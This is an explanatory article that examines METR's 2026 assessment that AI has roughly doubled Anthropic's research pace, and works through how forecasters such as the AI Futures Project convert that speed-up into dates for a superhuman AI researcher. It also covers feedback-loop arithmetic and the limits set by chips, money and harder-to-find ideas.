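There are some reasons to worry about METR's independence. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

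On the other hand, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Because they changed their minds after seeing private data, they are more credible than if the data had confirmed what they expected.

Anthropic gave a lower estimate in a public document in August, saying that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

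The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing in November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

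### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra works this out in three steps.

Progress comes partly from more training computing power and partly from better software, which uses that power more efficiently. If the two contributed equally in the past and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If software contributed two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

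Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, speeding up software progress by 2x to 3x requires a labour uplift of 4x to 9x, the square of the speed-up.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the uplift needed today is 10x, which would mean everyone at Anthropic thinking, reading and typing ten times faster, a bigger gain than having ten times as many staff.

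Anthropic's employees say informally that they are getting about 12x, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the 10x figure. The match is weak support, though, because the 10x could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic also used a very different conversion in April. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company claimed a fourfold productivity gain but estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. By that standard, 12x is far too little to double progress. Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post, also doubted the fourfold claim.

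### How much research does AI do?

In September, Anthropic began publishing a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts that share at under 1% in February 2026 and over 26% in August.

This is very fast growth, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude took over 26% of the old work and did it instantly, while people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if some of what Claude leads is work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

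In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

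A November follow-up from OpenAI, under the same main title, covers the cost of agents compared with staff, how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Success varied a lot with the kind of work, with agents handling 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents' computing time a day. That shows how much OpenAI values the agents, but spending can grow much faster than results.

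AI also completes much shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. These findings don't contradict METR's estimate, which is about well-specified tasks, but they are a reason not to assume that messier work is speeding up equally fast.

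### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out what it implies about labour uplift. Kwa assumes that research takes equal parts of coding and everything else, such as thinking and discussing results:

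research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If researchers produce eight times as much code and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This estimate changes little with how easily code can substitute for other work, provided researchers divide their time sensibly. They spend the time they save on other work if code is a poor substitute, and spend more time coding if it is a good one. In the second case, part of the eightfold increase comes from the extra hours spent coding.

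But an AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing eight by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code and an uplift of 2.1x. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave only about 2.7 times as much useful code. After considering these problems, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

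Greenblatt's formula converts labour uplift into software progress. The last row below gives the overall pace, assuming that software used to contribute half of all progress and that computing power keeps growing as before.

| | Taking all code at face value | With Rush's discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8x | 8x |
| Useful code | 8x | 2.7x |
| Labour uplift | 2.8x | 1.6x |
| Software progress | 1.8x | 1.3x |
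| Overall pace of progress | 1.4x | 1.2x |

So an eightfold increase in code could accompany progress that is only 20–40% faster. These results are below METR's 2x but don't refute it, because they count only AI's help with coding, and the code figures end in June, while METR's assessment runs to October.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

Self-reports have been even less reliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) estimates that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in that early-2025 trial, while the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect now, but the trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

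Companies' surveys have other problems. In May, METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Errors in self-reports therefore don't always exaggerate AI's usefulness.

METR started a new trial in August 2025, but Becker and colleagues concluded that its results were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate AI's effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. And it is hard to measure how long a task takes when a developer has several agents working on different things at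 once.

### Why testing the models is getting harder

METR is having similar trouble testing the models themselves. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

One difficulty is that the tasks have to keep getting longer, because a test can't measure how much better the next model is if the current one can already do nearly everything in it. AECI has this problem too, since Anthropic's models get close to full marks on more and more of its benchmarks. METR therefore added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).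 Paying skilled people to finish such tasks is slow and expensive. The human times for the new tasks are estimates, so any error in them leads to an error in the time horizon.

The open-ended work that matters for research is also difficult to measure, because a program can't score it. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these need expert judges, so they are slower to run and depend more on the judges' opinions. These two tests covered only public models, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic relies partly on unreleased ones, which may be better at this kind of work.

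## How do forecasters get from that speed-up to a date?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used six methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, based on METR's estimate and other data from Anthropic. Their dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, with most in the second half of 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement means less than it seems to. The earliest date comes from a model that had assigned the observed speed-up a very low probability.

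| Method | Main input | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste on a straight line | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of the capability index | How much more AI speeds up software research as its index score rises | July or December 2027 |
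| Tom Davidson's toy model | Strength of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | AI's contribution to the current pace | February 2027 |

The extrapolations of taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out any further speed-up from AI taking over more of the research. If their other assumptions are right, this makes their dates too late.

### How 2x becomes 1.7x

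Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's 2x pace and its 80% share for AI that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7x. That figure fits a logarithmic split, in which the causes multiply to give 2x. AI contributes 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Splitting the extra speed by addition would give 1.8x, so the choice of method makes little difference.

The inputs matter much more. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3x and 3x, the same 80% share gives 1.2x and 2.4x. With Tadepalli's 44% share for AI, the figure falls to about 1.4x.

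The first two steps of Cotra's conversion between pace and labour uplift fit in one equation. If w is software's share of past progress, U is the labour uplift and a is the weight of labour in software research, then:

pace = (1 − w) + w × U^a

The table uses w = 0.5 and a = 0.55, the weight in Ryan Greenblatt's formula, and assumes that computing power keeps growing as before.

| Labour uplift | Speed of software progress | Overall pace |
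|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 5x | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.5x |
| 50x | 8.6x | 4.8x |

So a 1.7x pace requires an uplift of about 5x, or 3.7x if software used to contribute two thirds of progress. The equation leaves out Cotra's third step, the faster exhaustion of easy ideas, so the uplift needed today is higher than these figures.

### Research taste on a straight line

The simplest of the six methods assumes that programming won't delay a SAR, and estimates when AI's research taste will match that of the best people. It measures taste in standard deviations across human researchers. If taste follows a bell curve, the median researcher is at 0, about 16% of researchers are above +1, about 2% are above +2 and roughly one in a thousand is above +3.

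ronbodkin, who built a variant of the AI Futures Model, says that in the original, AI's taste rises by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. An AI with a median researcher's taste would then match a one-in-a-thousand researcher after one year at that pace, or after six months at twice the pace. The table applies the same arithmetic to two starting points, with +3 standard deviations as the level a SAR needs.

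| AI's taste in September 2026 | At the 2025 pace | At 1.5x | At 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher (0) | September 2027 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| Bottom 2% of researchers (−2) | May 2028 | October 2027 | July 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 from their own version, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. They held the pace at its recent level throughout, with no further speed-up of research from AI. The date is still early because that level is already well above the historical one.

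Steady improvement in standard deviations is a strong assumption because it implies exponential growth in what the research produces. If a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets four times as much out of the same experiments as a median one, each standard deviation multiplies the value of experiments by about 1.6, and each year at the 2025 pace multiplies it by four.

The line also stays straight past the best humans. Another year at the 2025 pace would take AI from +3 to +6 standard deviations, a level that about one person in a billion would reach on a bell curve. No human data can show whether taste that good exists or how much it would be worth.

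The rate of 3 a year matters as much as the pace. At 1.5 a year, every waiting time in the table doubles. The steady rate also applies to all of research taste, including the hardest parts to train. In ronbodkin's variant, slowing only one of those parts pushes TED-AI into 2029.

### Extrapolating labour uplift

The labour method starts from how much more productive AI already makes people. The AI Futures Project had published a version for coding in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It predicts the Automated Coder (AC) from three numbers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were:

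- AI currently makes coding 2x as fast.
- The quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months.
- An AC corresponds to an uplift of 20x.

The method subtracts one from the uplift because an uplift of 1x means AI isn't helping. To get from 2x to 20x, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, which puts the AC's arrival in May 2028.

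The doubling time was the hardest number to choose. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x and then, seven months later, 4x. So (uplift − 1) grew 12-fold, doubling every two months. The August post lengthened this to about three and a half months because the Mythos model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

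Those judgements affect the date far more than the exact definition of an AC does. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the AC arrives in November 2027, six months earlier. The full AI Futures Model puts the AC at 32x rather than 20x, but using that figure delays the date by less than four months. That small effect is an advantage over extrapolating time horizons, where forecasters disagree about which horizon would correspond to an AC and whether any would.

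The November version applied an exponential to self-reported uplift across all research labour, and gave a date of mid-2028 for a SAR. Lifland and colleagues think this could be too late, because growth may be faster than exponential, or too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would have a limited effect, because it changes the starting level and not the growth rate. For example, if (uplift − 1) is really half what people report, the date moves one doubling time later. An exaggeration that grows as staff get more excited would cause a larger error, because it would make the trend too steep.

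Better data would help. Redwood Research considers careful surveys one of the best ways to measure how much unreleased models speed up work, but it complained in April that there was almost no public information about how Anthropic had run its survey.

### Automation levels and the capability index

Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research and development is at each level of automation. Lifland and colleagues extended the graph's trends and projected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in late 2027.

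A simpler calculation with one of Anthropic's figures shows how much the date depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from about 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% around February 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of AI-led to human-led work would grow by a constant factor every six months. That ratio grew about 35-fold from February to August. If it kept growing at that rate, Claude would lead about 92% of the work by February 2027 and over 99% by August 2027.

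Neither curve allows for the last few per cent of tasks being much harder than the rest. Even if people only decide what to work on, which could be a very small share of tasks, a company still wouldn't want to do without them.

The capability-index method compares AI's effect on software research with AI systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the effect has grown very quickly, each recent point on the index must have added more to it than earlier points did. The team assumes this will continue.

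For example, suppose AI had no effect on the speed of software progress in November 2025, but had raised it to 1.4x by May 2026 and 2.4x by November 2026. (If software contributes half of progress, the overall pace would be 1x, 1.2x and 1.7x on those dates.) If the index rose equally in each half-year, the first rise multiplied the speed of software progress by 1.4 and the second by 1.7. If the next two half-years each multiply it by 1.7 again, it reaches about 7x by November 2027. If the factor instead keeps growing, to 2.0 and then 2.3, it reaches about 11x.

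The team's own calculation put a SAR in December 2027 if staff's self-reported uplift is accurate. It gave July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because the whole effect must then have appeared within 12 months, which makes the trend steeper. The method therefore gives an earlier date when there was less automation in the past, which shows how heavily the result depends on a curve fitted to about a year of data.

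### When would progress keep accelerating by itself?

None of these extrapolations explains why progress should keep speeding up. The usual explanation is the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop could drive ever faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on what they call the returns to software research.

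Let S be the efficiency of AI software and Q be all the research effort so far. Each time Q doubles, S doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. In suitable units:

S = Q^r

dQ/dt = S

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dQ/dt = Q^r. The growth rate of software efficiency is then:

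(1/S) × dS/dt = r × Q^(r−1)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate keeps rising because Q only increases. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a constant exponential rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows. So progress keeps accelerating without more chips only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

The table shows what this means for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes three months.

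| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | About 6 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | About 19 months |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | About 10 months |

The calculation assumes that doubling the amount of AI labour doubles research effort, which isn't true if experiments also need chips. It also ignores the fact that better software can produce cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them. To include both, let each doubling of S give b doublings of research labour, and let each doubling of labour give a doublings of research effort. The condition for continued acceleration becomes:

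a × b × r > 1

If a is 0.55, Greenblatt's labour weight, and b is 1, then r must be above 1.8. If better software also made each AI researcher more capable, enough to raise b to 2, an r just above 0.9 would be enough. Estimates of r differ, so whether the condition holds is still disputed.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what METR's findings imply for each link. The link from capability to research labour, b, looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. Davidson raised the estimate of r only a little. Some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, but this explains less of the acceleration if AI caused most of it.

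Davidson argues that a doubled pace rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks in the link from labour to total effort, *a*. On those views, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. This argument is weaker if Anthropic also gave researchers many more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects it did. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

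Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Even if r is too low to sustain that acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

The team used Davidson's toy model of this loop as one of its six methods. The model gives superintelligence in about a year, so a SAR would have to arrive some time in 2027. Cotra gets a similar date for superintelligence by assuming that the acceleration compounds. But the toy model's date applies only if a software-only singularity happens. Erdil thinks such a singularity is unlikely within three years, and anyone who agrees can learn little from this method about the most likely date.

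### The AI Futures Model

The full model puts these pieces into one simulation. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More effective compute makes the simulated AIs better at coding and improves their research taste. The AIs, human staff and computing power for experiments together produce more research, which makes the software more efficient and raises effective compute again.

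The simulation uses a fixed projection for the growth of computing power, so companies in it don't respond to more useful AI by buying more chips. ronbodkin makes the same simplification, with computing power growing about 180% a year, and considers it reasonable over about two years unless the market crashes.

The forecasters also have to decide how much effective compute an AC needs. In the first version of the model, they estimated this from time horizons. By August the team could also use coding uplift or AI companies' revenue, and was surprised that all three methods gave quite similar dates. The forecasters still disagreed, with overall medians for the AC of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

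Because many inputs are uncertain, the team runs the simulation many times, each time drawing a value for every input from a range. In November the team kept the ranges from August but threw out every run that didn't match METR's evidence. Among runs in which AI had raised the pace to 1.7x by November 2026, the median date for a SAR was February 2027.

That is five to seven months earlier than the straight-line method gives, partly because the model lets AI speed up research further as it improves, and partly because the surviving runs usually start with better taste. In the median run, AI had already matched a median human researcher in September 2026. From that starting point, the straight-line method with a 2x pace gives March 2027, so the assumption about current taste probably explains most of the difference.

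The team also tried keeping only runs in which AI had raised the pace to 1.2x in May. This made the dates later, because most runs that reached 1.7x by November had been below 1.2x in May and were accelerating harder, even though going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months already sounds extremely fast. One extra data point can noticeably move the forecast. Mowshowitz says that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 rather than treating it as a possibility.

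### From AI research to everything else

The full model can also forecast what happens after a SAR. According to ronbodkin, its median for TED-AI is July 2027, about five months after its median for a SAR. The forecasters are more cautious, giving TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the model treats TED-AI as just another milestone in AI research. If that were right, anything that speeds up AI research would bring TED-AI closer. Many people who expect superintelligence to take longer dispute this, because they think a SAR would still need data from law, medicine, management and other fields, which it could collect only by working in those fields. METR studied AI research at one AI company, so its findings can't settle the disagreement.

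This criticism doesn't apply to the SAR dates. Someone could accept every calculation up to February 2027 and still expect AI to take many years to match top experts in everything else. Tadepalli, who had earlier published an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, thinks fuzzy tasks are a plausible bottleneck but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

### Why was the model so surprised?

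In Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of such a large speed-up was less than 4%. His version was the most aggressive, so the chance was even lower in Lifland's and Halstead's.

In the August calculation, with an uplift of 2x and a five-month doubling time, coding uplift should have reached about 2.5x by mid-November. That is only half the uplift of about 5x across all research labour that a 1.7x pace requires, and AI was probably helping less with the rest of the work than with coding.

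Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the model's inputs and its structure, but describe the analysis as highly preliminary. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AIs close to the AC level, which is plausible given the model's history. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. This was in large part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate suggests that the group overcorrected.

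The filter can select only among explanations of the speed-up that are already in the model, and in most of the surviving runs the speed-up comes from today's AI having good research taste. If it really comes from help with coding, AI's taste could be much worse than in those runs, and February 2027 would be too early for a SAR. In a revised version of the post on METR's findings, Davidson notes that the cause might be stronger coding help, better research ability or something else. The coding explanation fits better with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important work by itself.

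A rough calculation shows how much confidence the model should have lost. Suppose someone was 90% sure in August that the model was basically right, and thought that if it was wrong, a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. Bayes' rule then gives:

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.55

Confidence in the model falls from 90% to 55%, assuming METR's estimate is correct. If the true figure is nearer 1.4x, the model did better than it seems, but the filter selects the wrong runs and gives dates that are too early.

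July to September 2027 is a better starting point than February, because the straight-line extrapolation of taste doesn't depend on the model having been right about how AI speeds up research. The extrapolation still assumes that the recent pace will last and that AI's taste improves by 3 standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace.

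## What could slow progress even if AI can learn every skill?

Even an AI with every skill a researcher needs could improve slowly, because research also takes chips and money, and discoveries may keep getting harder to make. These limits cast more doubt on the forecasts for superintelligence than on those for a SAR. Most of the forecasts of a SAR in the second half of 2027 require little more than another year of recent trends. But getting from a SAR to superintelligence within months would require much faster progress than anyone has seen.

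### More researchers for the same chips

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and AI helps its staff prepare 1,000. The company can run the best 100, so it learns more than before, but probably far less than ten times as much.

How much the shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research effort, F, combines labour, L, with computing power for experiments, K:

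F = (m × L^ρ + (1 − m) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here m is the weight of labour. With a fixed stock of chips, extra labour can raise research effort without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's, L^m × K^(1−m), which has no ceiling, but each extra researcher adds less than the last.

Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use a much lower figure of about a third. They guess that 59–75% of research money goes on computing power and the rest on labour, and in a competitive market an input's weight should equal its share of spending. The table shows what extra labour achieves with no extra chips. Its last row is an illustration rather than an estimate.

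| Assumption | 10x the labour | 1,000x the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, labour's weight 0.55 | 3.5x the research effort | 45x | None |
| σ = 1, labour's weight 1/3 | 2.2x | 10x | None |
| σ = 0.5, labour's weight 1/2 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |

Data from OpenAI seem to count against short forecasts. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) notes that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, or about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. But tokens are a poor measure of labour, since an agent can use many of them on failed attempts. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, because if chips are scarce, better researchers will mostly run more informative experiments rather than more of them.

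METR's findings imply that software progress is already more than 2x as fast, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling as low as the one in the table unless much of that speedup came from extra chips.

Better software can also relieve the shortage, because it lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. This helps only if discoveries made on small models carry over to the largest ones. Ho and Whitfill want companies to test whether they do, and to assign computing budgets to researchers at random to see how much smaller budgets hurt their results. Until someone runs these tests, any estimate of how much labour matters relative to computing is mostly a guess.

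### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Erdil predicts late dates mainly out of doubt that a software-only singularity will happen soon. In the discussion with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, Erdil describes it as a loop that might deliver ten years of progress in six months, but would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to make it likely.

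Making ten years of progress in six months means a pace 20 times that of the past. If software supplied half of past progress, this requires a labour uplift of about 800x using Greenblatt's weight for labour, or about 60,000x using Ho and Whitfill's. Neither figure includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

A company could get that much extra labour by running huge numbers of copies of its best model, but the copies may not speed up progress much. According to Naam, experiments show that adding agents to a group solves many problems sooner but helps far less in solving harder ones, and sometimes the gains may stop altogether. Some research also has to happen in sequence. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still need to wait for experiments to finish.

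These arguments are about the number of researchers, but automated researchers would also be faster than people and eventually cleverer. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes Patel's estimate that AIs already work at about ten times human speed. A million copies of today's models might never produce an idea that one much better model would produce in an afternoon. Naam's evidence can't rule this out, because it comes from today's agents.

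Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research to speed up progress a lot, probably enough to remove AI's other weaknesses. For example, models still need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, a gap Kokotajlo expects to close quickly as research accelerates. Nobody has yet seen AI research run without people, so these forecasts are extrapolations.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

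The answer depends on whether the strength of the feedback loop, a × b × r, is above 1. Here a is labour's weight, b is how strongly better software increases AI research labour, and r is the returns to software research.

Ho and Whitfill estimate r in two ways. One uses the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates are above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1.

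The other uses figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled. In continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With two thirds of the weight on computing power:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So r is close to 1 before adjusting for the shortage of chips. Multiplying it by labour's weight of a third lowers it to about 0.3, and the same adjustment puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1.

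This result depends heavily on a and b. The table applies the OpenAI figures to both weights for labour (with Greenblatt's, r is 1.05) and assumes the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months.

| Labour's weight (a) | b | a × b × r | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 4 years | 55 years |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.3 years | 11 years |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
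| 0.55 | 2 | 1.15 | 1 year | 20 months |

The rows with b = 2 apply if better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. Davidson raised his estimate of b after METR's assessment, which makes those rows more plausible.

The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. Language model research draws on work in other fields and at universities, and neither measure of research effort counts all of it. Effort outside the companies probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. The OpenAI calculation assumes that software has improved at a constant rate, which may have stopped being true when reasoning models arrived.

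Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely if most software progress came from better data. Patel helped fund a study by the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and it found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than model design did. But most of the gains from data came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so if AI can do their job, it can probably improve the data too.

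### How weak is the loop?

The best-known sceptical estimate is in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, September 2026). Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam calls the estimate tentative and asks for better data. If Naam's measure of strength equals a × b × r, the product is between 0.1 and 0.2, lower than in any row of the table.

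Naam argues that returns diminish at every stage, from training to the time models spend thinking. If he is right, Anthropic needed more powerful AI just to keep progress at the same rate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view in November. According to Smith, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

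Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but in November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This makes an estimate of the loop's strength as low as 0.1 harder to believe, unless most of the acceleration came from extra chips. It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since a loop with a strength of 0.5 would also speed up progress for a while.

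A loop could still produce superintelligence before it fizzles out. In the table's third row, ten doublings take 12 years, but the first five take less than two and a half and make software 32 times as efficient. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a SAR from superintelligence. If it's four or five, Naam could be right about the loop and the short forecasts could still be only slightly early. If it's ten or more, the rows differ by decades.

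In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), another sceptic of fast takeoff, also expected a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies. Someone can therefore disbelieve in an explosion and still think a SAR could arrive in 2027 or 2028.

### Money, chips and reinforcement learning

Progress could also slow because companies run out of easy ways to use more computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted this for reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning uses, say, 5% of a company's computing power for training, the company can increase that amount tenfold by reassigning chips. Once reinforcement learning uses half, its computing power can grow hardly any faster than the total. The post therefore expected time horizons, which were doubling about every three and a half months, to return to doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027. A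 milestone five doublings away would then take 35 months to reach instead of about 17.

So far there is little sign of this slowdown. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites METR's November estimate that horizons have doubled every three to four months since 2024. An average over that long a period could hide a recent slowdown, but METR also found that Anthropic's progress sped up over the past year. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

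The limit on spending is firmer, but it comes later. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing power, and that figure was growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, its yearly spending would reach $160 billion by late 2027, $640 billion by late 2028 and more than $2.5 trillion by late 2029. No company can keep that up for long unless AI transforms the economy first. New chip factories also take years to build, so extra money wouldn't immediately buy enough chips.

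The money constraint is therefore a weak reason to doubt a forecast of 2027 but a strong reason to doubt one of 2030. It also gives forecasts a long tail. *METR Time Horizons* reports that some people inside AI companies expected AGI either during the rapid growth in chips or many years after it, when progress would depend on slower gains in efficiency. Someone with that view can think AGI is quite likely in 2028 and still see a substantial chance that it arrives in the 2040s.

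Companies can pay for chips with the revenue and investment that more useful AI brings in. This depends on customers adopting AI quickly, so slow adoption could delay superintelligence.

### How much delay would a deliberate slowdown cause?

Most of the short forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. A slowdown's effect on the forecast dates would depend on how long it lasted, and the slowdowns proposed in late 2026 differ enormously in length.

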